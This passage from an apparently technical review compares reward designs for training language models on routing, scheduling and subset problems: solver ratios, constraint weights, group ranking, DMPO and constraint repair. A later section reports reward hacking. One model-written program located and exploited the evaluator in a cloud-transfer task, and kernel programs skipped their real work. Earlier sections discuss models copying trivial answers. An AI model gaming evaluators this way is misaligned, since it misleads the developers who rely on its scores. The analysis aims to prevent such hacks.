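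Removing the penalty may not be enough. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a reward of 0.1 for the right format plus the ratio to the solver, with nothing more for an invalid answer. Its GRPO run on text problems still produced valid tours and cycles with an average quality of only 27%. But its GPG run also appears in *Forge*, which describes the reward with the penalty, so it isn't clear which reward these runs used.

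The untested variation in the last row divides the distance a tour saves over the copied list by the distance the solver's tour saves. Copying then earns 0, and search is worth trying even if it succeeds only slightly more than 10% of the time. The small penalty keeps an invalid route below a copied list, so a model early in training still has an incentive to learn the constraints. This reward works only for problems with a trivial answer to compare with, and subset sum has none. It also blocks only the shortcut the designer thought of, so a model could still earn a little by swapping two cities in the list, though it would earn much more by searching properly.

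### Adding constraints and quality together

Jiang and colleagues reward each constraint separately and then add a term for quality. If the answer has the right format, its reward is

$$R = \omega_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i c_i + \frac{\alpha}{1 + \text{gap}},$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint *i* and 0 otherwise, the weights ω set the importance of the format and of each constraint, and the gap is the answer's relative distance from the solver's. An answer in the wrong format earns 0. For tours, the format is worth 0.2, visiting every city exactly once is worth 0.5 and returning to the start is worth 0.3. They set α to 1.

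For a tour, 1 + gap is the length of the model's tour divided by the length of the solver's, so with α at 1 the quality term is the same ratio that *Forge* uses. The rewards differ mainly in how much an answer loses by being invalid. A route that misses a city but returns to the start keeps its 0.3, which gives a weak model some credit for partial progress.

The formula as printed has a serious flaw because it gives the quality term to any answer in the right format. A 60 km route that skips half the cities would have a quality term of 2 and earn 2.3 before the format credit, more than the near-optimal tour's 1.76. Elsewhere, the paper says the quality term is 0 for infeasible answers. The table above uses that version, and a developer who copies the reward should too.

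The feasibility terms make sense because fine-tuning had left the model with the opposite fault to copying lists. Most of its infeasible answers to 300 problems in orienteering, vehicle routing and independent sets broke a constraint only slightly, for example by travelling a little too far or slightly overloading a vehicle.

For orienteering, the distance limit therefore received half of the total weight on format and constraints. Reinforcement learning then used at most 3,200 problems of each type, with groups of eight answers. The table shows, in percent, the share of feasible answers and their average gap before and after this training.

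| Problem | Feasible before | Feasible after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89 | 91 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Orienteering | 54 | 92 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Vehicle routing | 59 | 80 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Maximum independent set | 80 | 83 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 98 | 98 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100 | 100 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100 | 100 | 11.0 | 10.9 |

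On orienteering, QR rose from about 53% to 88%, so the wider gap was a minor drawback. The share of problems solved to within a given distance of the solver's answer didn't fall noticeably, which supports the earlier explanation that the newly feasible answers widened the average gap. On vehicle routing, if the gap for the previously feasible answers stayed the same, the newly feasible ones had an average gap of about 15%.

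Reinforcement learning changed little on the other problems. The quality term may have preserved the good answers, but the KL penalty may have too. Its coefficient was 0.05, fifty times the one in *Forge*.

### Ranking answers within a group

Some problems have no good solver. Lin and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers only with one another. In RiVER, the reward for one answer in a group of *G* is

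$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is invalid,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is the best,} \\ \mathrm{clip}\left(\dfrac{G-1-r}{G-3},\, 0,\, 1\right) - 0.5 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *r* is the answer's rank and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Answers that tie share the average of their ranks. RiVER uses *s* directly as the advantage, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

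In a group of 15 copied lists and one attempt at search, the search earns 1 and each copy earns −0.04 if the search succeeds. If it fails, it earns −1 and each copy earns +0.04. Search therefore earns more than copying on average if it succeeds more than half the time. If all 16 answers are copies, they tie and each earns 0.

The bonus for the best answer is meant to counter frequency dominance, in which many mediocre answers together outweigh one good one. In the earlier example, RiVER reduces the combined weight of the nine mediocre tours from 2.6 to 1.7 times that of the best tour, so they still outweigh it.

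Ranking programs separately on each test also gives every test the same influence, whereas averaging raw scores gives more weight to tests with larger scores. Suppose one program scores 9,000 and 60 on two tests, where higher is better, and another scores 9,100 and 20. The second program has the higher average, although it is only 1% better on the first test and scores a third as much on the other.

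Lin and colleagues trained two models on 12 tasks from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, in which contestants write programs for optimization problems that have no known best answer. They ran each of the models' programs on ten hidden tests for its task. The table shows the models' ratings on ALE-Bench, a benchmark made from other problems in the same contest series.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | GLM-Z1-9B |
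|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 845 | 805 |
| Average raw score | 903 | 886 |
| 1 for the best answer, 0 for the rest | 926 | 915 |
| Scores normalized within each test | 935 | 929 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 931 |
| RiVER | 987 | 962 |

The order is the same for both models, so it is less likely to be due to chance than it would be with one model. Even so, Qwen3-8B's rating of 987 is lower than those of roughly three quarters of human contestants.

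The reward that Lin and colleagues call "binary" gives credit only to the best answer, which makes it very different from a feasibility-only reward. In the four-answer example, it would give credit only to the near-optimal tour and score the fair one the same as the route that misses a city. Its success shows that a two-valued reward can work if the threshold depends on quality. None of the rewards they compared scores all valid answers equally.

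RiVER also improved Qwen3-8B's score on USACO, a set of programming problems with exact answers, from 40.4% to 43.3%. Training with raw scores instead gave 40.2%, and training with evenly spaced ranks gave 39.7%. The bonus for the best answer seems to help beyond the training tasks, though a difference of three points on one benchmark is modest.

One of the contest tasks was to divide points into groups and link the points in each group with short connections. Before training, Qwen3-8B's best valid programs grouped the points by index number and largely ignored their positions. After training with either raw scores or RiVER, the model grouped points that were close together. RiVER's program was better because it kept adding the point nearest to the group so far, while the raw-score program measured every distance from one fixed starting point. This is direct evidence that a reward for quality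 can move a model away from an easy valid answer, although it comes from a single task.

The models in these experiments write programs, which may make good answers easier to find. A short program can try thousands of routes, whereas a model that writes a route directly has to search in its own reasoning.

### Changing the algorithm as well as the reward

*Beyond Mode Collapse* puts much of the blame on the training algorithm. It starts with a target distribution that gives better answers more probability,

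$$p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

where α controls how strongly the target favours the best answers. Maximizing average reward plus α times the policy's entropy (its randomness) is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of the policy π from this target, KL(π ‖ *p*\*), which the paper calls the reverse KL. GRPO has no reward for entropy, so the paper treats it as the limit in which α approaches zero and the target contains only the best answers.

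The reverse KL penalizes a policy only lightly for leaving out good answers. Suppose two tours are equally good and the target gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that always gives the same one has a reverse KL of only log 2 ≈ 0.69. The forward KL, KL(*p*\* ‖ π), would be infinite, because the policy never gives an answer that the target includes. Minimizing the forward KL would keep both tours, but it requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw without already knowing the good answers.

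This argument explains why training can leave out good answers, but not why it would favor poor ones. If the reward measures tour quality, training in the limit favors the best tour. The model settles on a mediocre tour only if training reinforces that tour before the model samples a better one, which is a sampling problem. If every valid tour earns the same reward, any drift toward poor tours has to come from other effects, such as chance or how reliably the model can produce valid tours of a given kind.

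The paper's method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), approximates the forward KL within each group of samples. It computes a target share *p*<sub>i</sub> for each answer from its reward and a current share *q*<sub>i</sub> from the model's probabilities, then penalizes the difference:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i - q_i)^2.$$

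Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage. DMPO multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the GRPO loss.

DMPO still needs a reward for quality. Under a flat reward, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every valid answer in the group, so the loss would preserve copied lists as much as good tours. The paper argues that rewards for validity alone do not push a model to improve.

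The choice of α also matters. The paper's appendix sets it to 1/15, but the main text recommends values between 0.8 and 1.2. In the four-answer example, α = 1/15 gives the near-optimal tour more than 99% of the target. At α = 1, that tour would get 38%, and the route that misses a city would get 15%.

With α at 1/15, the method may work differently from its description, because the target is so uneven that the current shares can't come close to it. If the average token probabilities of four answers lie between 70% and 90%, every answer's share lies between 21% and 30%. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model towards the best answer in each group, much as RiVER's bonus does. This could explain why DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which the paper calls surprising for a method meant to encourage exploration.

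On the ten text tasks from *Forge*, DMPO reached a QR of 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%, with almost the same SR. Quality among feasible answers was therefore about 53% for DMPO and 48% for GRPO. Nearly all of the gain in QR came from scheduling and subset selection, while results on the graph tasks got worse. The GRPO run in *Forge* reached a QR of 46.6% with a different training schedule, so the schedule may matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

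The effect looks larger in the training records for a version of the benchmark with pictures. With GRPO, answers shrank from about 600 tokens to under 200, and the reward leveled off at 0.75 after about 100 steps. With DMPO, answers stayed at about 400 tokens and the reward reached 0.85. The paper concludes that the model trained with GRPO had learned to take shortcuts and give minimal valid solutions, even though its reward depended on quality.

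The scores don't support this reading very well. GRPO raised the quality of feasible answers from 43% to 69% on the benchmark with pictures, so its shorter answers were better on the whole. DMPO reached 70%, and most of its lead in QR came from giving feasible answers more often.

GRPO also hadn't settled on one answer per problem. Its SR rose from 54.7% with one attempt to 96.0% with sixteen, which can't happen if every attempt gives the same answer. But DMPO found better answers with sixteen attempts, with a QR of 58.3% compared with GRPO's 51.9%, so it may well preserve more useful variety.

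### Making every answer valid

A program can also enforce the constraints. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called FALCON. As the model writes, a grammar for the problem blocks any token that would break the output format or name a city that doesn't exist. A repair program then fixes the remaining violations. In a tour, it removes repeated cities and inserts each missing city where it adds little distance. In vehicle routing, it splits overloaded routes, and in an independent set, it removes vertices until no two are linked.

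FALCON's answers were feasible on every test problem of the seven types that Jiang and colleagues used. With a single attempt, its average gap was 2.1% on orienteering and 5.4% on vehicle routing, compared with 4.3% and 8.3% for Jiang and colleagues' trained model. The FALCON paper miscopies some other systems' scores from Jiang and colleagues' table, so its comparisons need some caution.

A model fine-tuned on solvers' answers, without reinforcement learning, gave feasible vehicle routes 59% of the time. Adding the repair program raised this to 100% and slightly reduced the average gap, from 6.0% to 5.7%. The repaired routes must therefore have been at least as good, on average, as those that were already feasible. This is plausible if the model's infeasible routes were nearly optimal and only slightly overloaded, as Jiang and colleagues found.

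Repair would raise the average reward for search but not for copying. If search still succeeds 60% of the time with a quality of 0.8, and repair turns each failure into a tour of quality 0.6, search averages 0.72, while copying stays at about 0.3. Under a flat reward, every repaired answer would earn 1, so the model would learn nothing from the reward but would also have no incentive to copy.

Scoring answers after repair creates a different shortcut. A model could list one city and let the repair program build the rest of the tour, which might be fairly good even though the model contributed almost nothing. To prevent this, a developer could score the model's answer before repair during training, and apply repair only when people use the system.

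FALCON's training seems to do this, because it learns only from answers that are already feasible. It pairs the best one, *y*\*, with each of the others, *y*, and minimizes

$$-\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^*)}{\pi(y)}\right), \qquad w = \frac{\Delta}{\bar{\Delta}},$$

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the difference in objective value within the pair and Δ̄ is the average difference across the pairs. In the four-answer example, the near-optimal tour is 275 km shorter than the copied list and 75 km shorter than the fair tour. The weights are 1.57 and 0.43, so the model learns most from the contrast with the copied list. The route that misses a city is in no pair. Without this training, FALCON's average gap was 1.9% on tours instead of 0.9%, and 5.9% on vehicle routing instead of 3.5%.

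Repair is easiest on problems that have a trivial feasible answer, because a program can always move towards that answer by adding colours or removing vertices. A flat reward is also most dangerous on these problems. On subset sum, by contrast, repairing a set of numbers that misses the target can be as hard as solving the original problem.

### When the score for quality is hacked

One objection to a more detailed reward is that it gives a model more to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that, in reward shaping generally, each extra component is a new target, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

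In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) asked language models to improve algorithms repeatedly, without training the models. One task, CloudCast, was to move data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible, with a score of 1/(1 + cost). Gemini 3.5 Flash's best genuine algorithms scored about 0.01, which means a cost of about $99. Some algorithms that were not genuine scored above 0.015, which means a cost of less than $66.

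One of these programs searched the running functions for names containing words such as "eval" or "sim", then tried to use the evaluator to test many options and submit the best. Such an algorithm would be of little use outside the test, where there is no evaluator to call. Sakarvadia and colleagues found the cheating by reading the programs and then excluded scores above 0.015. This filter would also discard a real breakthrough, and it misses any cheat with an ordinary score.

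The case shows that a quality score needs protection from tampering, but it isn't evidence that a flat reward is better. A program that can reach the evaluator could probably exploit a feasibility check too. The graded score made the cheats stand out, whereas a flat reward would have given them the same 1 as a legitimate algorithm. The direct fix is to run the evaluator in a separate process that the submitted program can't reach.

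A flat reward is also the simplest reward in this section, yet copying earns nearly all of it without any exploit. Using few components limits the ways to exploit a reward program, but it doesn't help when the program measures the wrong thing. Adding tour length to the reward differs from adding a bonus for, say, mentioning relevant concepts, because the user wants a short tour.

A reward for speed is harder to protect from hacking than one for length because a program can gain speed without doing the intended work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks that appeared during training. In one, the program runs a kernel and ignores its output, and in another, it never reaches the branch that contains the optimized code. A check for correct output would accept these programs too, so the score for speed isn't the cause. Two possible remedies are to reward processor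 time spent in the model's own kernels, as Liu and colleagues do, and to penalize answers that a monitor flags.

### Choosing a reward

If a fast solver exists, the natural reward is a ratio comparing the model's answer with the solver's, with little or no penalty for invalid answers. The penalty makes more sense for a model that already gives good answers but breaks constraints by small amounts. A model that rarely finds a good tour may first need fine-tuning on the solver's answers, because no reward can reinforce tours the model never samples. The solver has to run on every training problem, but a simple one is enough because the model can still get a higher reward by beating it.

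When no solver is available, ranking is the best-supported option, though developers should still occasionally compare the answers with a trivial one. DMPO's loss can be added to any reward for quality, but the evidence for it is weaker, and its gains are small enough that longer or better-ordered training might match them.

Repair suits problems where users can't accept an invalid answer and a program can fix one with little computation. It also works with a model that has had no reinforcement learning, so it is worth trying before changing the reward.

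A feasibility-only reward remains reasonable when nearly every valid answer is good, which is close to true of the business problems that Tso and colleagues tested. On the crew-assignment problems, models almost never found a feasible answer, so scoring quality would add little until they could. Before training, a developer can check whether valid answers tend to be good by scoring the easiest ones for a few dozen problems. If these answers score close to the solver's, a feasibility-only reward loses little, but if they score 0.3, training may well teach the model to give them.
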